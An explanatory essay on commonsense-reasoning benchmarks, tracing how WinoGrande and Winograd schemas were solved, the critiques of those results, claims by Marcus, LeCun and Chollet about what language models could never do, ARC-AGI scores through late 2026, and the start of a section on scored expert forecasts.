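WinoGrande itself remained difficult for little more than a year. Google's T5, a larger model, reached 84.6% in early 2020 after fine-tuning, and in 2021 a system built on T5, called UNICORN, reached 91.3%. Three of WinoGrande's four creators helped to build UNICORN. The team didn't need 118,000 WinoGrande questions, because it used a bigger model and also trained it on other commonsense tests. The estimate of 118,000 was for 2019 models, so strictly it wasn't wrong.

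| Date | System | Method | WSC273 | WNLI | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Liu and colleagues | Word similarity and knowledge bases | 52.8% | | |
| 2018 | Emami's program | Rules and web searches | 57.1% | | |
| June 2018 | Trinh and Le | Substitution, 14 language models | 63.7% | | |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | Substitution, one larger model | 70.7% | | |
| May 2019 | BERT (Kocijan and colleagues) | Fine-tuning on students' problems and Wikipedia | 72.5% | 74.7% | |
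| July 2019 | Microsoft (He and colleagues) | Language model plus similarity | 75.1% | 89% | |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa | More text, fine-tuning on WNLI | | 89.0% | |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa (Sakaguchi and colleagues) | Fine-tuning on WinoGrande | 90.1% | | 79.1% |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | Substitution, no fine-tuning or examples | 88.3% | | 70.2% |
| 2021 | UNICORN | Larger model, fine-tuning on several tests | | | 91.3% |
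| | People | | 92.1% to 96.5% | 95.9% | 94.0% |

The two human scores for WSC273 come from different studies, and the lower one covers only about half of the sentences. RoBERTa scored two points below the lower human score and six below the higher one.

### WinoGrande scores in 2025 and 2026

Most laboratories have stopped reporting WinoGrande scores. In *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected results from the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only four of the models had a WinoGrande score, compared with 56 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The four models' average WinoGrande score, weighted toward stronger models, was about 85%.

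That is lower than UNICORN's score from 2021, but the models haven't got worse. UNICORN had trained on tens of thousands of WinoGrande questions. Developers now mostly use WinoGrande to test base models, which haven't yet been trained further to become assistants, and they show the model a few examples at most. The report *TuringLLM* (August 2026), for instance, describes a test of base models with five examples each.

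The leading models of 2026 would probably score close to the highest mark possible on WinoGrande, which is below 100%. Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues (2025), in *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset*, translated all 1,767 test questions by hand and found 89, or 5%, that were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. A model that always gave the sensible answer would lose marks on the wrongly marked questions and have to guess on the ambiguous ones. Differences between scores above 95% therefore mean very little.

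WinoGrande is still useful for testing small models. *MobileMoE* (2026) used it to test models designed for phones, without giving them any examples. *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (October 2026) reported scores between 54.7% and 58.6% for five experimental models with around 1.7 billion parameters each, about a hundredth as many as GPT-3. After training on 100 billion tokens, these models scored less than 9 points above the 50% expected from guessing.

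## What solving Winograd schemas did and did not show

RoBERTa scored 90% on WSC273 in 2019, which meant either that it had common sense or that the test didn't require it. The challenge's designers had ruled out the second possibility in advance, but several groups of researchers now argued for it and looked for ways a program could get the right answers without common sense.

### Sentences that word association can solve

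The designers had required sentences that a program could not solve just by counting which words occur together. Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, had people check the 273 sentences and found that 37 (13.6%) did not meet this condition. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People often write about repairing roofs and hardly ever about repairing trees, so a program can choose the roof without working out what happened.

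Trinh and Le's combined language models got 83.8% of these 37 sentences right but only 60.6% of the other 236. For one version of GPT-2, the figures were 91.9% and 65.7%. The clues clearly helped, but they appear in too few sentences to explain much of the models' overall scores. Leaving out the 37 sentences lowers GPT-2's score only from 69.2% to 65.7%. RoBERTa got 246 of the 273 sentences right, so even if it solved all 37 by association, it must have got at least 209 of the other 236, or 89%.

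A second test was more damaging to the early models. In 131 sentences, Trichelair and colleagues could swap the two candidates and the sentence still made sense. If Emma doesn't pass the ball to Janie although "she" saw that Janie was open, "she" is Emma, and after the swap it is Janie. The swap always changes the right answer, but Trinh and Le's models changed their answer in only 44% of the sentences, and their accuracy fell from 63.4% to 53.4%. Something about the candidates was influencing the choice. The GPT-2 model had the same weakness to a lesser degree. It changed its answer 63% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 67.9% to 61.8%.

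### Scoring both halves of a pair

In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) attributed the apparent progress on Winograd schemas to lax scoring, dataset artifacts (unintended clues in the test items) and knowledge that leaked in from large training sets. They retrained the RoBERTa model that had learned from WinoGrande and ran several tests on it.

Under a stricter scoring method, a model got credit for a pair only if it answered both halves correctly. A program that guesses then averages 25% instead of 50%, and one that ignores the changed word scores zero.

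"Back to Square One" (2021) tested for artifacts, which are clues that let a model choose the right answer without understanding the sentence, by removing information that a reader needs. For the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it is too large", one version deleted both candidates, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large". The other kept only the part containing the pronoun, "because it is too large". The model still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. If it beat guessing on such fragments, it was probably using artifacts.

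| Test set | Full text, single sentences | Full text, both halves right | Candidates deleted, both halves right | Pronoun's part only, both halves right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSC273 | 89.7% | 79.4% | 40.4% | 33.9% |
| WSC273 without the associative sentences | 89.5% | 79.1% | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| WinoGrande | 71.5% | 58.5% | 31.1% | 22.3% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

RoBERTa's drop from 89.7% on single sentences to 79.4% on pairs, where both answers must be right, is close to what random errors would produce, since 0.897² is 0.805. People score between 92% and 97% on single sentences, and they would lose several points on pairs too. The percentages imply that RoBERTa gave 28 wrong answers, each in a different pair out of 136. In each of those 28 pairs, it chose the same candidate for both sentences, as if the changed word made no difference.

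The results with deleted text are better evidence of artifacts, at least in WSC273. On the fragment containing the pronoun, the model beat guessing by about nine points, and that advantage disappeared when Elazar and colleagues left out the sentences that Trichelair's annotators had marked. Deleting the candidates is a less clean test, because a person who sees "doesn't fit into because it is too large" and has to choose between a trophy and a suitcase can use common sense to guess which was supposed to go into which. In any case, 40% is far below 79%, so most of the model's success depended on having the full sentence.

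### Knowledge from the training questions

Elazar and colleagues used "leakage" mainly to mean that a model could pick up the necessary facts during fine-tuning. In one Winograd schema, a ball crashes through a table because "it" is made of steel. One of WinoGrande's training questions is about whether a steel property or a wooden one is harder. A model trained on that question may have learned the fact it needs for the schema, but nothing about other materials such as styrofoam. They argued that there are far too many everyday facts to teach this way, so a fair test should use models that haven't been trained on such questions.

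Elazar and colleagues therefore tested six language models without fine-tuning. They replaced the pronoun with the right noun, hid the word that differs between the two sentences in each pair, and checked which of the two words the model gave a higher probability. After "because the trophy is too", for example, it should give "large" a higher probability than "small". The best of the six, ALBERT-xxlarge, got both sentences right in only 20.8% of WinoGrande's pairs. The researchers concluded that the models performed randomly.

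Their own figures don't quite support that. ALBERT-xxlarge was right about 58.7% of the individual sentences, which means it got both halves wrong in only 3.5% of pairs. In 76% of pairs, it chose the same word both times. Random guessing would get both halves wrong as often as both right. ALBERT-xxlarge got both right six times as often, so it had some relevant knowledge, but usually not enough to overcome a general bias toward one of the two words. On the original schemas without the associative sentences, it got 54.8% of pairs right, more than twice what guessing would give. Elazar and colleagues gave this result less weight because they had found so many artifacts in those schemas.

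### Rewritten questions

If a model understands a sentence, it should also understand a paraphrase. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *WinoWhat*, tested this on the 1,267 questions of WinoGrande's validation set, which has public answers. Each question is a sentence with a gap in place of a pronoun, and the researchers reworded it to put the gap at the end. In the same way, the trophy sentence could become "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase, and the thing that is too big is the ___." Five language models proposed paraphrases, and the researchers picked the best one for each question. They corrected 433 of the paraphrases by hand and dropped 82 questions that were already faulty.

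All ten models tested, from the Gemma 2, LLaMA 2 and OPT families, did worse on the paraphrases, by 6 to 12 percentage points. To find out whether memorisation caused the drop, the study added two older families whose training text is public and searched that text for the questions. The table gives the best model of each family.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Original wording | Paraphrase | Questions found in its training text |
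|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 (70) | 78% | 70% | Unknown |
| Gemma 2 (9) | 74% | 68% | Unknown |
| OPT (66) | 69% | 58% | Unknown |
| LLaMA 1 (65) | 77% | 67% | 22 |
| Pythia (12) | 63% | 52% | None |

Memorisation can't explain these falls. None of the questions were in Pythia's training data, and its score still fell by 11 points. LLaMA 1's training data contained 22 of them, mostly as examples in academic papers, but the model did not do significantly better on those than on the rest. Memorisation may explain falls on the older schemas, however. Another group had found 58% of them in the text used to train LLaMA 1. On a sample of 100 of the older schemas, the largest LLaMA 2 model's score fell from 88% to 66% after paraphrasing, whereas on 100 WinoGrande test questions with unpublished answers it fell only from 79% to 70%.

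Gevers and colleagues concluded that WinoGrande overestimates the models' reasoning. That may be right, but they changed the scoring along with the wording. On the original questions they used Trinh and Le's partial score, which compares the probabilities of the words after the gap. Nothing follows the gap in the paraphrases, so there they compared the probabilities of the candidates themselves. A model that generally finds "suitcase" a likelier word than "trophy" then leans towards the suitcase in both halves, which is the very bias that partial scoring removes. The new score also handicaps longer candidates. Gevers and colleagues regard it as the better measure, and they suggest themselves that it could account for the drop. To find out how much of the fall comes from the wording, somebody would have to paraphrase the questions and leave the gap where it was. (Some paraphrases were also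 awkward. In a sample of 100, three annotators agreed that 85 were acceptable.)

Newly written questions seemed to produce a larger gap between models and people. For *WSC+*, Zahraei and Emami (2024) had language models write 3,026 questions. GPT-4 answered 68.7% correctly and people 95.1%. But fewer than half of the questions are ordinary schemas. In the rest, the correct answer is "neither", as when Emily borrows Alice's camera "but she dropped her book". GPT-4 chose Alice. This is a fault, since a reader should notice when a sentence doesn't settle who is meant, but it is different from misreading an ordinary schema.

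### Models without special training

Kocijan and colleagues accepted most of Elazar's case but pointed out that it concerned models trained on the task and did not apply to the more recent successes of models without that training. GPT-3, for example, scored 88.3% on WSC273 without fine-tuning.

Better evidence came in January 2025, when Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues examined whether the last few errors on old tests came from the models or the tests, in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They gave the questions to several models, inspected every question that any model missed, and removed the bad ones. They removed only five of the 200 Winograd sentences. The models got no training questions or solved examples, and most were told to think step by step.

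The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 3 of the remaining 195 sentences, and OpenAI's o1 missed 5 at its highest setting. Each wrong answer can make only one pair wrong. If the same error rates hold for complete pairs, Claude would get at least 97% of them right and o1 about 95%, compared with 79.4% for the fine-tuned RoBERTa. Strict scoring therefore no longer changes the best models' scores much. Weaker models from the same months were still unreliable. Gemini 2.0 Flash missed 22 sentences and Mistral Small missed 39.

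The schemas had been on the web for years, so the models' training data surely included many of them. But the models can't simply have been repeating memorized answers, because most of them failed on an equally public sentence, in which someone stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it "because it got full of ink". The coffee got full of ink, but these models chose the pen, which is associated with ink. The designers had hoped their sentences would provoke this kind of mistake in any program without common sense.

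A broader reply to the charge of artifacts is that an artifact is specific to one set of questions. A pattern in English that gives away the answers to Winograd schemas doesn't help with arithmetic or reading a table. Vendrow and colleagues also gave the same models cleaned-up tests of school mathematics, logic, tables and reading comprehension, and the two best averaged about 1% errors across all five areas, including Winograd schemas. Each test may have its own clues, but it is hard to believe that one model relied on a different trick for every test without training on any of them. This argument applies to general models but not to RoBERTa, which had trained on one task and could do only that.

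Some of the remaining errors were odd. An earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet calculated that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses, then added one more because there is no such thing as a fraction of a bus. That rule is common sense, but 737 was already a whole number. The model made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number.

### Four lessons from the challenge's authors

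Davis and Morgenstern, two of the challenge's three designers, co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. They had wanted a test that was easy for people, easy to mark and an adequate measure of commonsense reasoning. They wrote that the challenge had failed on the last point, and they drew four lessons from it.

1. Be careful with proxies. The developers had assumed that a system that solved the schemas would be able to reason with common sense, and also that it would be able to act intelligently. They had good arguments for both assumptions, but not "solid enough", and both turned out to be false.
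2. Don't assume that a machine must do a task the way people do it. Common sense and the ability to reason with it had seemed essential for working out what a pronoun refers to, and they weren't.
3. Cover the whole range of the ability. Only one schema dealt with what people know about other people's beliefs, none raised an ethical question, and hardly any required knowledge of crafts such as knitting.
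4. Expect a trade-off between tests that are easy to mark and tests that settle the question. The developers had chosen ease of marking when they decided not to require explanations.

The lesson about coverage is sensible, but better coverage would not have kept this test useful. Kocijan and colleagues thought language models would likely solve schemas on the missing subjects too. Requiring explanations would probably not have kept the test useful for long either. In 2026 Claude explained that a box doesn't fit inside a writing pen, which is just the kind of reason the developers would have had to grade, and a good reason doesn't prove that the model reached its answer that way.

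The most fundamental of the four lessons is about method. The developers had trusted Winograd schemas as a proxy for common sense because they thought no system could solve them without it.

### Is commonsense reasoning still unsolved?

Around the time ChatGPT appeared, Kocijan and colleagues judged that commonsense reasoning "still stands as one of the major challenges facing AI". They noted that, beyond problems with pronouns, language models often gave nonsensical answers, vision systems produced physically impossible interpretations, and robots understood very little of their surroundings. They also doubted that any collection of short questions could test common sense properly, and suggested having systems read a long document and answer questions about it freely.

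Some recent work supports them. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested whether models that do well on WinoGrande and three similar tests also do well on eight other tasks that depend on unstated everyday knowledge. They compared 23 models, allowing for each model's size and its scores on other kinds of tests. Scores on the four tests were most useful for predicting performance on two of the eight tasks, which involved people's false beliefs and the physical plausibility of events, and were nearly useless for sarcasm. WinoGrande and its paraphrased version also ranked the models differently.

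This is good evidence that a WinoGrande score is a poor proxy for common sense in general. It is weaker evidence of how much common sense current models have, because all 23 models belong to families from 2024 or earlier and some of the tasks had only a few dozen questions. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) concludes that language models do well on standard tests but often fail when the conditions change slightly. This thesis has a similar limitation, because its experiments on whether models judge the plausibility of events consistently come from a 2021 study of RoBERTa and other models.

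*BrainBench* (2026) is a test designed to expose gaps in commonsense reasoning. GPT-4o scored 39.7% on it, but by March 2026 GPT-5.4 had reached 74.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 80.3%, both with extended reasoning. The models averaged 95% on the easiest category of question and about 40% on each of the two hardest. Because the questions were designed to expose weak spots, they reveal more of them than ordinary use would. Stronger models have also come out since.

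"Unsolved" was a fair description of the models that Kocijan and colleagues knew, but it is now too strong for written language. The leading models of late 2026 would very probably solve almost any new schema that met the six conditions, and they use everyday knowledge in tasks they weren't specifically trained for. They still make mistakes that no sensible adult would make, which matters to anyone who wants to rely on them unsupervised. The description fits robots better, though their difficulty is partly in using their hands and not only in understanding.

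### The claim that failed

The challenge's designers had claimed that a program could not beat guessing on these questions without figuring out what was going on, as people do. RoBERTa was the counterexample, and a better one than the stronger models that came later. It scored 90% on their test, but on WinoGrande, which has questions of the same kind, it answered both questions correctly in fewer than 60% of pairs. It could use its knowledge of trophies and suitcases only to choose between two nouns. Later models have far more general ability, but the claim is still false, because one program that succeeds by other means is enough to refute it.

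A defender could answer that RoBERTa responded correctly to the changed word in 108 of the 136 original pairs, and that this should count as figuring out what is going on. The designers' sentence would then be true, but it would no longer support their expectation that a program that solved their schemas could use its knowledge for other tasks, because RoBERTa could not.

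## Claims about what language models could never do

RoBERTa could choose between two nouns and do little else, so it was reasonable to doubt that language models would ever know much about the world. Several critics said what such models lacked and gave examples as evidence. It is easier to ask a program what happens to a cup when somebody pushes the table than to check whether it understands physics.

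### Marcus and Davis's stories

Ernest Davis, who had helped design the Winograd schema challenge, tested GPT-3 within months of its release with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had criticised neural networks since the 1990s. They published their article on 22 August 2020, with a headline that GPT-3 "has no idea what it's talking about".

In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis (2020) gave the model the openings of short everyday stories to continue. In one, the hosts of a dinner party find that their dining table is wider than the living-room doorway. GPT-3 had them cut the door in half with a table saw, when they could have turned the table on its side. In another, a lawyer whose suit trousers are stained remembers that he has a clean and stylish bathing suit, and GPT-3 had him wear it to court. In a third, someone drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, and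 GPT-3 continued the story with that person's death.

Marcus and Davis disclosed that they had designed the stories to be hard and tried them first on a computer game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They threw out the ones that the game continued sensibly, without recording how many there were. The number of failures among the rest therefore doesn't show how often GPT-3 went wrong in general. But a model that understood everyday life would rarely have made such mistakes, and they were evidently easy to find.

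The criticism was of GPT-3 alone, but the explanation for its mistakes implied a prediction about other models. The explanation was that GPT-3 had learned how words go together but not how the world works. If that was right, a bigger model with the same training should keep making mistakes of this kind.

Later models stopped making these particular mistakes. In January 2020 Marcus had given GPT-2 similar problems, and when one trophy was added to two others on a table, it gave the total as "five". The blog post *My Bet* later tested a newer version of GPT-3 on these problems. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that GPT-3 solved the problems GPT-2 had failed, and that GPT-4 solved the ones GPT-3 had failed. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI and was arguing that one should "never bet against deep learning", so he had no reason to look for exceptions.

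A model retested on published questions may have been trained on them. Marcus and Davis themselves raised this objection in 2023, when a psychologist reported that a newer GPT model could pass tests of reasoning about other people's false beliefs. The standard stories in those tests appear in many academic papers. By then, Marcus and Davis's own stories had also been on the web for more than two years.

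Others suspected that somebody was typing in some of GPT-3's answers by hand. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes asking GPT-3 why Donald Trump's tweets might be correlated with events in distant countries. GPT-3 had previously replied with nonsense about the prices of corn and krill, but now it gave the same sensible answer every time, that there was no known reason. A hand-typed answer would be identical every time, but further training or a less random setting could also produce this result.

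One way to test whether a model has only memorised an answer is to ask it new questions of the same kind, as *My Bet* did with Marcus's older problems. Memorising the answer about trophies would not help a model with a question about plates or cups. Better evidence came later from the cleaned-up tests by Vendrow and colleagues, on which the best models made very few mistakes.

Marcus did not think that fixing the examples affected his argument. In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, he granted that newer models were more fluent and that many individual mistakes were gone, but he blamed the remaining ones on "a lack of world models", meaning internal representations of how things unfold over time. In *A knockout blow for LLMs*, he repeated an argument he had made since 1998, that neural networks can generalise within the range of their training data but tend to break down outside it.

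This thesis could be true even if models now give sensible endings to every story from 2020. It is also hard to refute with examples, since a critic can always find another mistake. The fair test is how often models fail on problems that are new to them. If that rate keeps falling without anyone adding a world model by hand, the models have either learned one or don't need it.

### LeCun's table

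Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that training on text would not be enough because text leaves out things everybody knows. LeCun had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on neural networks. In a January 2022 interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, he gave the example of an object on a table. Everybody knows that if you push the table, the object will move too. "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," he said. He concluded that however powerful a machine trained on text might be, "your GPT 5000 or whatever it is, it's never gonna learn about this".

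LeCun's impossibility claim was conditional on machines learning from text alone. He thought text contained only a tiny part of what we need to know, and that writing the missing facts down by hand, as the Cyc project had tried to do for decades, was hopeless. He had no doubt that machines could learn physical common sense, and he expected them to learn it mainly by watching video and predicting what would happen next. He didn't object to statistics, and told Fridman it was quite possible that intelligence is "just statistics".

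GPT-4 came out in March 2023, fourteen months after the interview, and correctly answered that the object would move with the table. Aschenbrenner wrote that it did so "with ease". It had probably not learned the answer from LeCun, because nearly all of its training text was older than the interview. A model tested today has surely been trained on the interview. GPT-4 could also take images as input, so it may not have learned from text alone. GPT-3 was trained only on text, and it solved 88% of the Winograd sentences, many of which depend on facts about falling, fitting and breaking.

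LeCun's premise was doubtful. Physics textbooks do explain why an object moves with the surface under it, usually with a block on a cart and a paragraph about friction. More importantly, a model can learn this from text that never explains it, as it can with the sizes of Bar-Hillel's boxes and pens. People write about spilling coffee when somebody bumps the table, about waiters carrying glasses on trays, and about conjurors who whip a tablecloth from under plates that would normally move with it.

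On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun made a more general argument about quantity by comparing two numbers.

- A large language model trains on about 10^13 tokens (words or pieces of words) of about two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through them.
- A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 20 megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 10^15 bytes, or some fifty times as much.

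He inferred that most of what we know comes from observing the world and acting in it. Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of it may contain far more knowledge than a byte of vision. The objection is a good one, because most of the child's 10^15 bytes are nearly identical views of the same few rooms. Children born blind receive none of those bytes but still learn that a cup on a table moves when the table does, which shows that the number of bytes received through the eyes is a poor measure of what a learner needs. They learn this by touching things, however, which no text-trained model can do, so intelligence may still need some contact with the world.

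LeCun also didn't accept that a right answer shows understanding. In the same interview he said that language models "don't really understand the physical world". He compared them to someone who answers a question automatically while concentrating on something else. He said that such a model "doesn't think about its answer" but retrieves it.

Changing the question can test whether a system is retrieving an answer or working it out. The leading models of 2026 would very probably still answer correctly if the object were a marble, the table had ice on it, or somebody jerked the table away very fast. A system that does so has at least some usable knowledge of how objects behave. But LeCun is right that describing what happens to a cup is a different skill from carrying a tray of them. His other examples were clearing the dinner table and filling the dishwasher, which he said any ten-year-old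 can learn in one go.

LeCun's general thesis has become broader over the years. In 2022, he and Jacob Browning wrote in an essay, which Marcus quotes in *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?*, that a system trained only on language would never come close to human intelligence, however long it trained. That claim may never be properly tested, because the leading developers no longer train on language alone. They add images and sound, and they also train their models by trial and error on problems with answers that a computer can check.

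By December 2025, LeCun's criticism also covered more synthetic data, more human trainers and new forms of learning by trial and error. On the podcast episode The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), he said the whole approach was "just never going to work" as a path to superintelligence. In April 2026, he told an audience at Brown University that the industry's bet on language models reaching human-level intelligence was "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). His company, AMI Labs, had just raised more than a billion dollars to build models that learn from video and other sensory data.

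This claim is still open. The failure of LeCun's table example should lower our confidence in it, because he chose the example to show what such models could never learn. But the failure weakens only one argument for the claim. A machine could still be unable to lay a table even if it knew everything people have written about tables.

### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, took more care than most critics to find a test that a program couldn't pass from memory. In 2019 he published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, and defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it has had. He argued that skill alone didn't prove intelligence, because a developer can make a system almost arbitrarily skilled at a task with enough training data or hand-written rules. Deep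 Blue, for example, was very skilled at chess but couldn't learn anything else.

Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, then an input grid without its output. The solver has to work out the rule from the examples and produce the missing output with every cell correct. This is the first example from one of the published puzzles, with G for green, Y for yellow and dots for black.

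```
Input            Output
. . . . . .      . . . . . .
. . G . . .      . . G . . .
. G . G . .      . G Y G . .
. . G . G .      . . G Y G .
. . . G . .      . . . G . .
. . . . . .      . . . . . .
```

Two black cells, each with green cells on all four sides, have turned yellow. In the other examples, some green lines leave a gap, and the black space beside them stays black. The rule is therefore to turn black cells yellow wherever green completely encloses them. The final grid is much larger and has enclosed areas of many cells, so a solver that had learned to fill only single cells would fail.

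Most people see this in a few seconds. They need to know what an object is and what it means to be inside something, but they don't need language or factual knowledge. Every puzzle has a different rule, and Chollet kept the puzzles used for the official scores secret, so memorising the published ones was little help.

Chollet thought that language models worked mostly by memorizing a vast number of small procedures from text and applying whichever one fit the question. He thought such a system could become good at anything well covered in its training data, but couldn't put together a new procedure for a problem unlike any it had seen, and that making it larger would only give it more procedures. For several years the scores were consistent with this view. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020 and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024, although OpenAI had used vastly more computing to train the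 later model.

### o3 and its bill

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI and ARC Prize, the organisation that Chollet had co-founded to run the test, announced the results of a new model called o3. It solved 75.7% of 100 secret puzzles, at a cost of about $20 a puzzle. In a second run with 172 times as much computing, it solved 87.5%, which at the same rate would have cost roughly $3,400 a puzzle. ARC Prize estimated that a person would solve one for about $5.

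OpenAI had included most of the published practice puzzles in o3's training, which the rules allowed. The version it sold to the public the following April was a cheaper model that scored only about 53% at its medium setting. Neither fact changes the main result, which is that scores rose from about 5% to above 75% within a year on a test that AI systems had failed for five years.

ARC Prize released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, and renamed the original set to ARC-AGI-1. The new puzzles had the same format, but a solver often had to combine several rules or apply a rule differently depending on context. The *ARC-AGI-2* page on the tracking site AI Stats lists scores of 4.9% for o3-pro in June 2025 and 9.9% for GPT-5 in August.

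ARC-AGI-3 followed in 2026 with a quite different format, small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to press buttons to find out what they do, work out the goal, and then plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games, but ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported early scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's model and 0.18% for Anthropic's.

The low scores lasted a few months. The figures below are from ARC Prize's *Results*.

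| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

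Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, is the exception. It solves four-fifths of the harder grid puzzles but almost none of the games, so whatever ability the puzzles measure isn't enough for exploring an unfamiliar world.

### How GPT-6 Astra played the games

The record score depended heavily on how the testers connected the model to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two setups. In the standard setup, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and its best score was 62.7%, at a cost of about $26,000. In the second, OpenAI's software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condensed long histories. Astra then scored 99.9%, at a cost of about $19,000. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with notes alone.

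In its notes, Astra described each game in a compact code of its own, recording where the objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step is the colour of a mechanism. ARC Prize calls these notes symbolic world models.

If that description is right, Astra was building what Marcus had found missing, in games it had presumably never seen. Marcus has long argued that AI needs explicit symbols and rules alongside neural networks, so he could claim some credit, but Astra's network produced the rules itself, without a separate rule system.

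The result also counts against LeCun's 2024 claim that language models "certainly can't plan". But the games are far simpler than a kitchen, since they are deterministic and each has a fixed goal.

Before the launch, ARC Prize's staff also wrongly predicted that even an AI that could solve the games would need many more moves than people, because it would have to explore more. They had tested about 500 members of the public to get a baseline. Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

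### Was something added?

Chollet called o3's success a genuine breakthrough when the result came out, but he did not treat it as a refutation. He said that o3 could recombine its knowledge into a new procedure while working on a problem, which earlier language models could not do, and that no amount of extra computing would have given GPT-4 such a score.

Good evidence supports this reading. GPT-4o and o3 differed in how OpenAI had trained them and in how long they worked. OpenAI had trained o3 by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes out long chains of reasoning and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. GPT-4o replied almost at once, while o3, in the expensive run, made 1,024 attempts at every puzzle. GPT-4.5, which was much larger than GPT-4o but lacked the training in reasoning, scored only about 10% in early 2025. In June 2024, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt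 scored about 50% on a public set of the puzzles with GPT-4o itself. He had it write about 8,000 small programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. GPT-4o could evidently produce the right rule, but it needed a search to find it.

The claim that bigger models with the same training would not solve ARC was probably true, but it was narrower than many people thought. Chollet now seems to have been wrong when he called language models an off-ramp on the road to AGI, meaning that the field would have to go back and take another route. OpenAI described o1, the predecessor of o3, as a language model trained by reinforcement learning to reason, and the systems that solved all three of his tests came from the same line of development.

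A critic who says that "something" must be added should say beforehand what it is, since almost any improvement can be described afterwards as the missing ingredient. Chollet did this better than most. He had recommended combining neural networks with a search over possible programs for years, and o3's long reasoning is related to that, though only distantly, because the search is in ordinary language and the model learned how to do it.

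With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% on the games in the more favourable arrangement, so it no longer needed to reason at length before each move. This doesn't show that predicting text is enough, because OpenAI had trained Astra to reason, and it could still reason across turns by trying something and seeing what happened.

ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI. It said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so the usual complaint about shifting standards does not apply. The score is also incomplete evidence by Chollet's definition. He wanted to measure skill relative to practice, and counting moves covers only the practice a player gets inside the game. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many similar games and puzzles Astra worked through in training. The human players also had uncounted practice, from a lifetime of handling objects and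 perhaps a few thousand hours of video games.

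## Mathematics and the scored forecasts of 2022 to 2026

Marcus and LeCun said what language models lacked, but they seldom attached a probability or a year to their claims. Since 2022, several large groups of experts have made forecasts with both, so we can measure the size and direction of their errors. Most expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and their errors were largest on mathematics.

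A common measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, $(p-x)^2$, where $p$ is the probability someone gave an event and $x$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. Someone who answers 2% scores almost zero if the event doesn't happen and 0.96 if it does. A single bad score proves little, because events with a true probability of 2% happen one time in fifty. Several bad forecasts that err in the same direction are harder to explain by luck.

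### Three forecasting exercises

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate change. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate probability forecasts, mostly on world events. Over four months they answered 172 questions and tried to persuade each other. The rules encouraged arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The institute froze the answers on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

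The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is larger and takes about 15 minutes to complete. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, sends it to people who have published at leading AI conferences. The survey had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, when about 15% of the people contacted replied. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the December 2024 round. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace defends the survey against several criticisms but advises readers to treat the answers as rough estimates.

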